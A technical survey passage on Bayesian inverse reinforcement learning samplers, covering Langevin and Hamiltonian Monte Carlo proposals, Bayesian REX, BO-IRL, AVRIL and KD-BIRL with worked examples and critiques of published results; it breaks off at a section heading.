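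The paper's gridworld experiments compared the MAP estimate with the posterior mean, using the same prior and likelihood for both. When the prior was the Gaussian that had generated the true rewards, MAP had the lower value loss in all four settings that compared them, with 0.16 against 2.21 in one and 0.77 against 0.90 in another. With a uniform prior, the MAP weights were further from the true weights than the mean's were in all four settings, although the paper describes MAP as consistently better on both measures. Even with the Gaussian prior, the MAP weights were only slightly closer (0.83 against 0.86 in the smallest problem). The exact posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error if the model is right, so this small difference could be due to chance, to a chain that had not converged, or to the expert, which acted optimally although the model assumes it chooses at random.

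The optimiser also converged in much less computing time than the sampler, which needed many more iterations and ran a planner in each one. This comparison does not show how much gradients would speed up sampling, because a sampler has to cover the whole posterior, while an optimiser stops at a peak.

### 2012: the Langevin proposal

A year later, Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, used the gradient in a sampler. If f(R) is the likelihood times the prior, the proposal is

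R̃ = R + (τ²/2) ∇log f(R) + τε

where ε is a vector of independent draws from a standard Gaussian and τ sets the step size. The middle term, the drift, moves all rewards uphill, and the last term adds noise. The proposal comes from Langevin dynamics, a continuous random motion whose long-run distribution is proportional to f. With very small steps the chain would hardly need an acceptance rule, but steps of a useful size distort the distribution, and the Metropolis-Hastings rule corrects this.

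Because of the drift, the chain proposes uphill moves more often than the reverse moves, so the q terms no longer cancel. The density of proposing y from x is

g(x,y) = (2πτ²)^(−D/2) exp( −‖y − x − (τ²/2)∇log f(x)‖² / 2τ² )

for D rewards or feature weights, and the acceptance probability is

min{ 1, [f(R̃) g(R̃,R)] / [f(R) g(R,R̃)] }

In the two-state example at (0.4, 0.6), let τ = 0.5 and suppose the random draw is ε = (0.7, −0.3). The drift is (−0.05, 0.05) and the noise is (0.35, −0.15), so the proposal is about (0.70, 0.50). Its likelihood is 0.836 times that of the current point, but the gradient there makes the reverse move 1.19 times as likely as the forward one, so the chain accepts with probability 0.995. As printed, the 2012 formula for g has x − y where it should have y − x, which reverses the sign of the drift. With that formula, the acceptance probability would be 0.70. It is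 unclear whether the program had the same error.

Each proposal still requires planning because the likelihood in f(R̃) depends on the optimal Q-values of R̃. The density of the reverse move, g(R̃,R), also depends on the gradient at R̃, which depends on the optimal policy there. In the example, the proposal crosses the point where the two policies tie, so the old policy would give the wrong values.

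### Step size and the number of rewards

Langevin proposals can take longer steps than a random walk because the drift partly offsets the drop in acceptance from longer steps. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) quantifies this for a posterior of d independent Gaussians. A random walk that changes all coordinates at once has to shrink its steps in proportion to 1/√d, and the number of steps it needs grows in proportion to d. With Langevin proposals, the step size shrinks only as 1/d^(1/6) and the number of steps grows as d^(1/3). Going from 10 rewards to 1,000 multiplies the number of steps by 100 for the random walk and by about 4.6 for the Langevin chain. The best acceptance rate is about 23 per cent for the random walk and 57 per cent for the Langevin chain.

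Dobson, Sanz-Serna and Zygalakis (2026) derive these rates more generally in *Optimal scaling of MCMC algorithms* and show how to build gradient-based proposals whose steps shrink even more slowly as d grows.

The Langevin rate assumes that the log density has well-behaved derivatives up to the seventh order and that the chain has already converged. A reward posterior with kinks lacks a continuous first derivative, so the theory does not guarantee this rate for it. If the chain starts near the peak of a high-dimensional Gaussian, it rejects nearly all proposals of the recommended size. It needs steps proportional to 1/d^(1/4), and the time to reach the bulk of the distribution grows as √d.

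*Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* also warns that Langevin proposals are very sensitive to large gradients. For each observation, the absolute values of the gradient's components add up to at most 2α/(1 − γ), or 20 when α = 1 and γ = 0.9. With 1,000 observations, the total can reach 20,000. At τ = 0.1 the drift is 0.005 times the gradient, so the absolute values of the drift's components could add up to 100, in a box where each reward has a range of only 2. A chain that starts where the gradient is this large would overshoot and reject its proposals until someone reduces τ.

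Correlation between the rewards also limits the Langevin chain. On the ridge with 400 observations, the difference between the two rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so τ has to be of that order. The gradient is zero along the ridge, so the chain diffuses there like any random walk. Preconditioning, which stretches the proposals to match an estimate of the posterior's shape, can help a great deal, but Choi and Kim's proposal uses a single τ for all directions.

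### A mixture of reward functions

Choi and Kim designed the sampler for demonstrations by several agents with different aims. Each trajectory comes from one reward function, but nobody knows how many reward functions there are or which trajectories share one. Their prior on the groupings is a Dirichlet process, which does not fix the number of groups in advance. Each iteration has two parts:

1. For each trajectory, propose a group with probability proportional to the number of other trajectories in it, or a new group with probability proportional to a constant. Draw a new group's reward function from the prior. Accept or reject by the ratio of the trajectory's likelihoods.
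2. For each group, make one Langevin proposal for its reward function, using only the trajectories in that group.

Suppose the constant is 1 and the other nine trajectories form groups of five and four. The sampler proposes those groups with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and a new group with probability 0.1. It has to solve a planning problem for every new group it proposes and for every Langevin proposal, so it can have many to solve in one iteration.

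They compared the method with two others. The first runs Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning separately on each trajectory. The second, EM-MLIRL, alternates between assigning trajectories to groups and fitting one reward function to each group by maximum likelihood. The user has to choose the maximum number of groups for EM-MLIRL.

The gridworld had 8 × 8 cells and 16 features, one for each 2 × 2 block, and three reward functions generated the trajectories. With few trajectories per agent, all the methods had similar value losses. With more, the mixture sampler did significantly better than EM-MLIRL, whether EM-MLIRL allowed three, six or nine groups. It also converged in much less computing time. Choi and Kim attribute this mainly to EM-MLIRL solving a full inverse reinforcement learning problem several times in each iteration, while their sampler makes a single proposal per group.

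In the highway problem, three simulated drivers with different preferences about lanes, speed and collisions each provided three 40-step trajectories. The table shows the average value loss over ten data sets, with standard errors.

| Method | Loss for the observed drivers | Loss for a new trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Separate inference | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.41 ± 0.00 |
| EM-MLIRL, up to 3 groups | 4.53 ± 0.96 | 4.14 ± 0.88 |
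| EM-MLIRL, up to 6 groups | 0.89 ± 0.57 | 0.82 ± 0.53 |
| Mixture sampler, uniform prior | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 0.32 ± 0.04 |
| Mixture sampler, Gaussian prior | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 0.30 ± 0.04 |

None of these comparisons isolates the gain from the gradient. Separate inference has one trajectory for each reward function, whereas the mixture sampler can pool three, which could explain the drop from 0.52 to 0.35 regardless of the proposal. EM-MLIRL is not a sampler. The paper does not test the same mixture model with random-walk proposals, which would settle the question. It also does not report acceptance rates or effective sample sizes, and it relies on general theory for its claim that Langevin proposals are more efficient.

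A third experiment used the video game *Mario Bros.* The researchers had a simulator but no complete model of the game, so planning was impossible and they used a model-free method of inverse reinforcement learning.

### 2026: dividing the trajectories among processors

Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, used the same kind of mixture but returned to random-walk proposals. Their sampler adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to a group's 16 feature weights and accepts or rejects the result. It plans with 100 rounds of soft value iteration, which replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth approximation.

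To speed this up, they divided the trajectories among several processors. Each processor updates the groups and rewards for its share, and the program merges the results after every sweep through the data. The test used 20 trajectories from two types of expert on a 10 × 10 grid. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the inferred groups match the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance.

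| Workers | Time for 100 sweeps | Speed-up | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.15 s | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.91 s | 2.76 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 9.70 s | 4.24 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 8.58 s | 4.79 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.28 s | 4.00 | 0.035 |

The speed-up was largest with eight workers, but the grouping was then little better than chance. Katupilla and Lakshminath trace this to the merging step, which treats two groups as the same only if their weights agree to within 10^(-6). Workers change the weights independently, so the step soon counts one group as several. With 16 workers, the program counted 16 to 18 groups instead of two.

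They call this an engineering problem, but more tolerant matching alone would not make the sampler exact. With eight workers, each has only two or three trajectories, so its accept-or-reject step uses only part of the evidence about a group's reward. They propose having workers assign trajectories to groups in parallel while a single process updates the weights, which would deal with both problems.

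The estimated rewards are also in doubt. With one worker and 500 sweeps, the sampler grouped all the trajectories correctly, but after scaling each weight vector to unit length, the average distance between true and estimated weights was 1.355, close to the 1.41 between two vectors at right angles. Some of the error may come from changes to the weights that hardly affect behaviour. The step size may also have contributed, since 500 random steps of 0.01 typically move a weight by only 0.22, while the prior has a standard deviation of 1.

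### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A Langevin chain draws new noise at every step and so keeps changing direction. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) keeps its direction for many steps. It treats the reward function as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is −log f(R), so that probable reward functions lie in valleys. The particle also has a momentum v, with one component per reward. Each proposal begins with a new random momentum from a standard Gaussian, followed by a number of "leapfrog" steps of size h:

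1. v ← v + (h/2) ∇log f(R)
2. R ← R + hv
3. v ← v + (h/2) ∇log f(R)

The final position is the proposal. The energy is H = −log f(R) + ½‖v‖², and the chain accepts with probability min{1, exp(H_start − H_end)}. A perfect simulation would conserve energy, so the chain would accept every proposal. The leapfrog steps introduce an error proportional to h² for long paths, so a distant proposal can still have a high chance of acceptance. A path with one leapfrog step ends at R + (h²/2)∇log f(R) + hv, which is the Langevin proposal with τ = h.

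The difference matters on a ridge. With h = 0.1 and a momentum of 1, a particle that stays inside the box travels 2 units along the two-state ridge in 20 steps. A random walk with steps of 0.1 needs about 400 moves to cover the same distance.

According to *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2012), the number of leapfrog steps that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) needs to reach a nearly independent point grows as d^(1/4), where d is the number of dimensions. If the work in each step is proportional to d, total computation grows as d^(5/4), against d² for a random walk. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, every leapfrog step needs the gradient at a new reward function, and therefore the optimal policy there. Planning usually takes much more work than that estimate assumes, so the saving comes from solving fewer planning problems. If the posterior is smooth enough for the theory to apply,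 16 times as many reward parameters would require about twice as many planning problems per independent draw with HMC and 16 times as many with a random walk.

The path length is hard to choose. If it is too short, the chain moves like a random walk, and if it is too long, the particle turns around and wastes computation on the way back. Hoffman and Gelman (2011) automated the choice in *The No-U-Turn Sampler*. Their variant, NUTS, extends the path by one step, then two, then four and so on, each time choosing at random whether to go forwards or backwards in simulated time. It stops when the path, or one of the sections it was built from, begins to double back. It then picks an eligible point on the path as the next draw.

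Stopping when the particle turns back towards its start would violate detailed balance, because the same rule applied from the end point might produce a different path. NUTS avoids this by extending the path in both directions, and it also tunes h during warm-up. After four doublings the path has 15 new points, so one draw requires planning for up to 15 reward functions.

### 2024: PolicyWalk-HMC

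Bajgar and colleagues built PolicyWalk-HMC, which combines NUTS with the original reward posterior, as a baseline to separate the benefit of HMC from that of their own method, ValueWalk. PolicyWalk-HMC drops the grid and treats rewards as continuous. At each leapfrog step, it plans, computes the Q-values by matrix multiplication, and differentiates them while holding the policy constant. Bajgar and colleagues justify this by noting that a small enough change in the reward does not change the optimal policy, except at the boundaries between regions.

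Holding the policy constant gives the exact gradient within each region. Kinks at the boundaries between regions make the simulation less accurate but do not bias the samples. A leapfrog step remains reversible and preserves volume even if the gradient jumps, and the acceptance rule uses the correct posterior density at both ends of the path.

The loss of accuracy can still be large. In the example with x and y, twenty observations make the slope jump from −40.5 to 40.5. A leapfrog step that changes R(x) by 0.01 across the kink can raise the energy by as much as 0.4, lowering the acceptance probability to 0.67. A change of 0.05 can raise the energy by 2 and lower the probability to 0.13. Halving h reduces the energy error of a single step about eightfold where the posterior is smooth, but only halves it at a kink.

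This baseline roughly provides the comparison missing from the 2012 paper. With nine states, HMC was barely faster per effective sample than the original walk, but with 144 states it was about 13 times faster. Besides not using gradients, the original walk differs from HMC in changing one reward at a time on a grid. Bajgar and colleagues tuned HMC's step size but not its mass matrix, which plays the same role as preconditioning. They found some rewards very tightly correlated, so tuning the mass matrix might have made HMC even faster.

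*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used this combination to choose which demonstrations to request from an expert. It restarted the chain after each new demonstration, so the warm-up had to be repeated each time. In the environment with the shortest chains, warm-up made up a third of the steps in each run.

### Langevin dynamics for observed learners

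Another line of work combines Langevin dynamics with inverse reinforcement learning but solves a different problem. *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2021) considers an observer watching agents that are still learning. Each agent adjusts a parameter vector θ, for instance the settings of its policy, by following noisy estimates of the gradient of its expected reward R(θ). The observer sees the successive values of θ and can recover the noisy gradients from their differences.

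The observer runs a Langevin chain on θ, but cannot choose where the agents evaluate their gradients. The algorithm therefore weights each observed gradient by how close the agent's θ is to the chain's current position. In the long run, the chain visits each θ in proportion to exp(βR(θ)), where β is a constant, so the logarithm of the visiting frequency gives R(θ) up to scale and an added constant.

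In Krishnamurthy and Yin's method, each sample is a setting of the agent's parameters, and all the samples together yield one estimate of the reward. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, each sample is itself a reward function, and the spread of the samples measures uncertainty. Krishnamurthy and Yin's observer does not need to plan or know the transition probabilities, but it does need to see the agents learn, so a record of an expert's actions is not enough.

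*Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2023) bounds the distance between the chain's distribution after k steps of size h and the target distribution. The bound is on the order of kh√h + exp(−kh). The first term grows as errors from the finite step size accumulate, and the second shrinks as the chain runs. If we ignore the constants, reducing each term to 0.005 takes about six million steps.

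Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents the 2021 method as a way to infer the aims of an adversary's adaptive sensors, such as radars. The monograph also has a chapter on "Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning", but there "Bayesian" describes the observed agents.

The weighting by distance makes the method converge slowly, because an agent almost never evaluates its gradient exactly at the chain's current point. *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy and Snow, 2026) replaces the weighting with a ratio of two ordinary averages, which restores the usual Monte Carlo convergence rate.

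## 2020 to 2024: attempts to avoid planning for every proposal

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo covers the posterior in fewer steps than PolicyWalk, but every step still requires planning. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers proposed several ways to avoid most of this planning, but each drops part of what makes the original sampler exact.

### Proposals multiplied by planning

When every state has its own reward, a walk that changes one reward at a time needs a number of proposals proportional to the number of states, N. Planning for each proposal takes on the order of N³ operations per round of policy iteration. Without PolicyWalk's reuse of old policies, the total work therefore grows as N⁴, so doubling the number of states multiplies it by 16.

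The times Bajgar and colleagues measured on small grid worlds grow more slowly than this, but still steeply. Going from 9 to 36 states multiplied PolicyWalk's time per effective sample by about 10, and going from 36 to 144 multiplied it by 27. If going to 576 states multiplied it by 27 again, one effective sample would take almost two hours and 400 would take a month. PolicyWalk-HMC's time rose by factors of 5.2 and 4.4 over the same two steps. If it rose by 4.4 again, 400 effective samples with 576 states would take about nine hours.

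Describing the reward with a few features reduces the number of proposals but not the planning each one requires. If R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a short list of features and w their weights, the chain explores the weights instead of N separate rewards. But the optimal Q-values still have to satisfy one equation for every state and action. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses the road network of the Swedish town of Börlange as a test, with 20,199 states, six actions and only three unknown reward weights. A chain over three weights might need a few thousand proposals, but each one requires an optimal policy for the whole town. Solving the linear equations for a single policy by direct elimination would take about 8 × 10^12 operations, although a method that exploits the small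 number of turns at each junction would take far fewer.

### Planning in continuous spaces

If the states are continuous, like the positions and speeds of a robot arm, policy iteration and PolicyWalk's test of the old policy would both have to cover infinitely many states. The usual substitute for policy iteration is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which gives an approximate answer. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that training a deep Q-network easily takes hours and a sampler would have to repeat this thousands of times.

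Errors in planning enter the acceptance rule, so the sampler would remain inexact even on faster computers. Balakrishnan and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to plan in two continuous tasks. In one, a simulated robot arm, the results varied enough between runs that they trained three times for each reward function and averaged the likelihoods.

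Small errors matter because the likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all observed choices. Suppose the expert chose between two equally good actions in 100 states, and training makes the chosen action's estimated value 0.1 higher than the other's in each state. At α = 1, each choice's probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.525, but the likelihood rises by a factor of about 130. A chain that stores this inflated likelihood will reject most later proposals, even if the neighbouring reward functions are just as good.

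### 2020: Bayesian REX and ranked trajectories

The likelihood requires Q* because it compares the value of each observed action with the values of the alternatives. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) replaced it with a likelihood that compares whole trajectories. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* describes their method, Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), and *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* presents an earlier version.

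The data are a set of trajectories and a list of judgements about which of two trajectories is better. Under a reward function R, the probability of judging trajectory τ_j better than τ_i is

P(τ_j better than τ_i | R) = exp(βR(τ_j)) / [ exp(βR(τ_i)) + exp(βR(τ_j)) ]

where R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory and β sets how reliable the judgements are. The likelihood is the product over all judged pairs. Nothing in it depends on an optimal policy, so the sampler needs neither a planner nor the transition probabilities.

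If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then R(τ) = w·Φ_τ, where Φ_τ is the sum of φ(s) over the states in the trajectory. The program computes each Φ_τ once and stores it, so evaluating a proposal then takes one dot product per trajectory.

In the two-state example, if each state is its own feature, the weights are the two rewards. One trajectory visits s1, s2 and s2, and another stays in s1 for three steps, so their stored features are (1, 2) and (3, 0). With weights (0.4, 0.6), their returns are 1.6 and 1.2, and with β = 1 the model gives a probability of 0.60 that the first is preferred. With weights (0.8, 0.6), the returns are 2.0 and 2.4, and the probability falls to 0.40. The optimal policy differs between these two reward functions, but the sampler can compute both probabilities without solving for it.

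For Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 64 features and 12 trajectories, compared in all 66 pairs. Each proposal takes 768 multiplications for the returns, plus the comparisons. Generating 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop without using its graphics processor. They say standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor per sample, which comes to over a century for 100,000 samples.

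The samples are correlated, so they are equivalent to a smaller number of independent draws. At each step, the chain adds Gaussian noise with a default standard deviation of 0.005 to each weight and rescales the weight vector to unit length. Even if it accepted every proposal, the correlation between a weight and its earlier value would take about 1,270 steps to fall by a factor of e. The Atari chains ran for 200,000 steps, with the first 5,000 as burn-in. On a flat posterior, the remaining 195,000 would be equivalent to only about 77 independent draws. The actual number could be higher, because the chain has less distance to cover on a narrower posterior. Brown and colleagues list rapid mixing among the assumptions behind their results.

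The ranking likelihood is also more convenient because its logarithm is concave in the weights. This holds because each judgement depends only on the difference between two linear functions of the weights. The action likelihood can have separate peaks because Q* is convex in the reward, but the ranking likelihood doesn't involve Q*. Requiring the weights to have unit length can still create separate peaks.

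#### Where the features come from

The 64 features are the outputs of a neural network's second-to-last layer. Before sampling, Brown and colleagues trained the network to predict the rankings and to do several tasks that need no rewards, such as predicting the action between two successive frames, predicting what comes next, and estimating how much time separates two frames. They then froze everything except the last layer, whose weights the chain samples.

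The posterior therefore leaves out uncertainty about the features. If the network's features omit something that matters to the reward, no choice of weights can recover it. In the racing game *Enduro*, features trained without the ranking task led to a score of zero.

The demonstrations came from partly trained game-playing agents and were ranked by their true game scores, which the learner did not otherwise see. After sampling, Brown and colleagues trained one policy on the posterior mean reward function and another on the most probable reward function found (MAP). The table compares the two policies' average scores with those of T-REX, an earlier method that fits a single reward function to rankings.

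| Game | Best demonstration | Posterior mean | MAP | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Both policies beat the best demonstration in every game, and the posterior mean policy beat T-REX in three of the five. The paper's appendix prints the same scores with the mean and MAP columns swapped, but a separate evaluation of *Enduro* agrees with the order used here. Training each policy took 50 million frames of reinforcement learning, so the method still requires planning, but only once after sampling instead of once per proposal.

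#### What the rankings replace

Bayesian REX can be compared with the older approach on small grid worlds, where planning takes little computation. Brown and colleagues generated 100 random 6 × 6 grids with four features and measured each method's policy loss. The table gives the results for 20 demonstrations.

| Data for Bayesian REX | Data for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | Loss, Bayesian REX | Loss, older method |
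|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked random behaviour | Optimal behaviour | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Ranked random behaviour | The same random behaviour | 0.006 | 3.078 |
| Optimal behaviour | Optimal behaviour | 0.034 | 0.009 |

The large loss in the second row is expected because the older method used a rationality coefficient of 50, which treated random moves as nearly optimal choices. In the third row, Bayesian REX had no rankings, so the program generated random trajectories and ranked them below the demonstrations. This lost much of the information in the expert's actions. When an expert turns left at a junction, that choice is evidence about every route that begins on the right, and the action likelihood uses planning to extract it. A ranking provides information only about the states in the ranked trajectories.

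With fixed features, the Metropolis-Hastings rule in Bayesian REX is exact, so a long enough chain samples its target correctly. The target is p(w | rankings), which differs from the posterior that PolicyWalk samples. Someone who has only an expert's unranked actions cannot use Bayesian REX without inventing rankings.

### 2020: choosing which reward functions to plan for

Balakrishnan and colleagues still used the likelihood of the expert's actions but computed it fewer times. Their method, BO-IRL, applies Bayesian optimisation, a search technique for functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate, to the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations. Each evaluation requires planning for one reward function.

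The search fits a Gaussian process to the values found so far. For any other reward function, this model gives a predicted value and a standard deviation, which is small near evaluated reward functions and large far from them. The search then chooses the reward function with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best value so far, counting a failure to improve as zero. It plans for that reward function to find its value, updates the Gaussian process and repeats.

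#### A kernel for reward functions

A Gaussian process needs a kernel, a function that sets how strongly the value at one point predicts the value at another. A standard kernel uses the distance between the two points. This works badly for reward functions because adding a constant to every reward can move a point a long way without changing the likelihood. The search would then do planning for reward functions whose likelihood could be determined without it.

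Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore compare reward functions by their effect on trajectories. For each of several expert trajectories τ, the program generates random trajectories τ' of the same length from the same starting state, and computes

ρ_τ(R) = exp(R(τ)) / [ exp(R(τ)) + Σ_τ' exp(R(τ')) ]

where R(τ) is now the discounted return. With only one random trajectory, this is the Bayesian REX formula for β = 1, apart from the discounting. With ten expert trajectories, each reward function becomes a list of ten numbers, and the kernel is

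k(R,R') = exp( −‖ρ(R) − ρ(R')‖² / 2l² )

where l sets how quickly the influence fades with distance.

Adding a constant to every reward raises the returns of all these trajectories equally, so ρ stays the same. Potential shaping, described in the first section, adds γ^L Φ(s_L) − Φ(s_0) to the return of a trajectory with L steps. All the trajectories start in the same state s_0, so the Φ(s_0) term cancels. The γ^L Φ(s_L) term approaches zero only as the trajectories become long. At γ = 0.9, γ^L is still 0.21 after 15 steps, the length of the demonstrations in their grid world. Computing ρ needs no planning, so the program can compare many candidates before choosing one.

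#### The results and what they count

The table shows the average number of iterations each method took to find a reward function whose optimal policy matched the expert's total reward. The percentages are the shares of runs that succeeded.

| Method | Grid world | Road network | Point-mass maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| BO-IRL, new kernel | 16 (70%) | 2 (100%) | 51 (80%) |
| BO-IRL, standard kernel | 30 (50%) | 9.5 (80%) | 28 (20%) |
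| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 631 (80%) | 98 (80%) | not available |

BO-IRL needed about 40 to 50 times fewer iterations than the sampler in the first two tasks, but it also plans for each of its starting points before the search begins. The rewards had only two or three unknown parameters, and Balakrishnan and colleagues leave rewards with more parameters to future work. As in Choi and Kim's 2011 comparison, the test ends once a method finds one good reward function.

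BO-IRL picks each point to evaluate because it might improve on the best value so far, so the points are not posterior samples, and the number in a region reflects the search rather than the region's probability. A broad region of fairly good reward functions can hold more total probability than a narrow peak, yet the search may visit the peak more often. The spread of the Gaussian process measures uncertainty about the likelihood of a given reward function, not uncertainty about the reward. It shrinks to almost nothing once the program has planned for that reward function, even if many others explain the expert's behavior equally well.

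Someone who wanted samples could treat the Gaussian process's prediction as the log-likelihood and run a chain on it without further planning. The prediction would have to be accurate everywhere the chain goes, since an error of 1 in the log-likelihood changes the density by a factor of about 2.7.

On the road network, the search found long bands of good reward functions that all made the same trade-off between travel time and left turns. Ridges like these slow PolicyWalk down. The sampler's draws stayed close to the true reward and missed other regions that Balakrishnan and colleagues describe as equally probable. If both methods used the same likelihood, this suggests slow mixing, because under a uniform prior a converged chain would visit equally likely regions of the same size equally often.

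A higher likelihood did not always mean a better reward function. In the robot-arm task, one reward parameter sets how close the gripper must get to a target. Later in the search, BO-IRL found a reward function that had a higher likelihood but allowed a very generous distance, and the success rate of the resulting policy fell. The likelihood in this task is itself estimated from three training runs. In the grid world and on the road network, BO-IRL computes the likelihood by planning with a known model, and approximates it only between the points it evaluates.

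### 2021: AVRIL and two neural networks

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaced sampling with approximate variational reward imitation learning (AVRIL), which trains two neural networks together using only recorded demonstrations. It needs no simulator or transition probabilities.

The first network takes a state, and optionally an action, and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for its reward. These define a Gaussian distribution q that approximates the posterior. The second network, Q_θ, outputs a Q-value for each action and predicts the expert's choices using the usual exponential formula.

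Variational inference normally chooses q to maximise

E_q[ log p(D | R) ] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations over rewards drawn from q. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q is from the prior p. Computing the first term exactly would require planning for every reward drawn from q, since each has its own optimal Q-values. Training would also require differentiating through the planner. AVRIL instead uses the single network Q_θ for all rewards.

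#### The Bellman penalty

If the two networks were independent, Q_θ could imitate the expert while q stayed at the prior. A penalty links them. For any Q-function, the Bellman equation implies a reward, and AVRIL requires that reward to be likely under q. For each demonstrated step from (s,a) to (s',a'), the program maximises

log p(a | s,Q_θ) − KL( q(R(s,a)) ‖ p(R(s,a)) ) + λ log q( Q_θ(s,a) − γQ_θ(s',a') )

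where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Bellman constraint is soft in the sense that the networks can violate it at a cost. It differs from the "soft Bellman equation" of maximum-entropy methods, which combines the Q-values of all the next actions with a smooth version of the maximum. AVRIL uses only the action that the expert took next.

In the two-state example at (0.4, 0.6), switching in s1 has a Q-value of 5.8 and staying in s2 has a Q-value of 6. If the expert does both, the implied reward of s1 is 5.8 − 0.9 × 6 = 0.4, which is correct. If the expert mistakenly switches back from s2, the next Q-value is 5.82 and the implied reward of s1 is 0.56. An expert who follows the exponential formula regularly makes such mistakes, and they raise the implied reward of the step before. In a random environment, AVRIL also uses only the observed next state instead of averaging over all possible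 next states.

#### Where the approximations enter

A single Q-function cannot represent a distribution over rewards. In the earlier example with two peaks, being able to choose between x and y is worth up to 8.1 at either peak. Under the mean reward, x and y are equally good, so the choice is worth nothing. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges the problem and calls the joint training "theoretically suspect". Bajgar and colleagues blame the single Q-function for overly narrow reward distributions.

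The Gaussians add a second approximation. AVRIL gives each reward its own mean and variance, with no correlation between states, so it cannot represent a ridge. For the two-state ridge with 400 observations and a standard Gaussian prior on each reward, the exact posterior gives each reward a standard deviation of about 0.71, although the difference between them is known to within 0.11. The independent Gaussians that minimise the divergence used in variational inference give each reward a standard deviation of only 0.11. This is roughly right across the ridge but loses most of the uncertainty along it.

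The penalty also directly affects the width of q, so the reported uncertainty depends partly on λ, which the user chooses. Under a standard Gaussian prior, if the implied reward of a state-action pair is always zero and λ is below 1, the formula above is highest when the variance of q is 1 − λ, however often the pair appears in the data. If λ is above 1, nothing prevents the variance from shrinking to zero.

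AVRIL trains in minutes. In the largest test, it learned from daily intensive-care records to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. A second version of the test also asked it to predict whether they would give antibiotics. AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision of the methods compared in both versions. A policy trained afterwards on the learned reward did nearly as well, which suggests that the reward contained much of what drove the predictions. In three simulated control tasks, AVRIL reached the demonstrator's level with at most 15 trajectories.

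These tests measure imitation. In a grid-world test of the uncertainty itself, the standard deviations were largest where the expert seldom went. That is the right pattern, but it does not show whether the standard deviations are the right size. AVRIL keeps only one part of the original model unchanged, the exponential formula for the expert's choices.

### 2023 to 2024: estimating the likelihood from other reward functions

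Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to sampling but did all the planning before the chain starts. Their method, KD-BIRL, has three steps:

1. Draw a fixed set of reward functions, plan for each, and record what an optimal agent does. Each record contains a state s_j, an action a_j and the reward function R_j behind it.
2. Use the records to estimate how likely any state-action pair is under any reward function.
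3. Run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with this estimate as the likelihood.

The estimate in step 2 is a conditional kernel density estimator:

p̂(s,a | R) = Σ_j K((s,a),(s_j,a_j)) K'(R,R_j) / Σ_j K'(R,R_j)

Both sums run over the records. K and K' are Gaussian functions that equal 1 when their two arguments are the same and fall towards zero as the distance between them grows. The formula is a weighted average of how often agents did something similar to (s,a), and agents with reward functions close to R get the most weight.

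For example, suppose the two-state problem has two training reward functions, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.6), each with ten records of an optimal agent's first action in s1. The agent always switches under the first function and always stays under the second. The proposal (0.5, 0.6) is 0.1 from the first and 0.3 from the second, so K'(R,R_j) = exp(−(distance/0.2)²) gives weights of 0.78 and 0.11. If K counts only exact matches, the estimated probability of switching is 0.78/(0.78 + 0.11), or 0.88.

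An optimal agent with the reward function (0.5, 0.6) would always switch, so smoothing has lowered the estimate from 1. The exponential model with α = 1 would give 0.52. The two values differ because the training agents are optimal, while the exponential model describes an expert who often errs. KD-BIRL also estimates the probability of the state and action together, so how often the expert visits a state counts as evidence. Its posterior would therefore differ from PolicyWalk's even with unlimited training data.

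The number of planning problems equals the number of training reward functions, however long the chain runs, and it can be zero if demonstrations with known reward functions already exist for related tasks. *KD-BIRL* (2024), the published version, focuses on such settings, which Mandyam and colleagues suggest can occur in medicine and biology.

#### The guarantee

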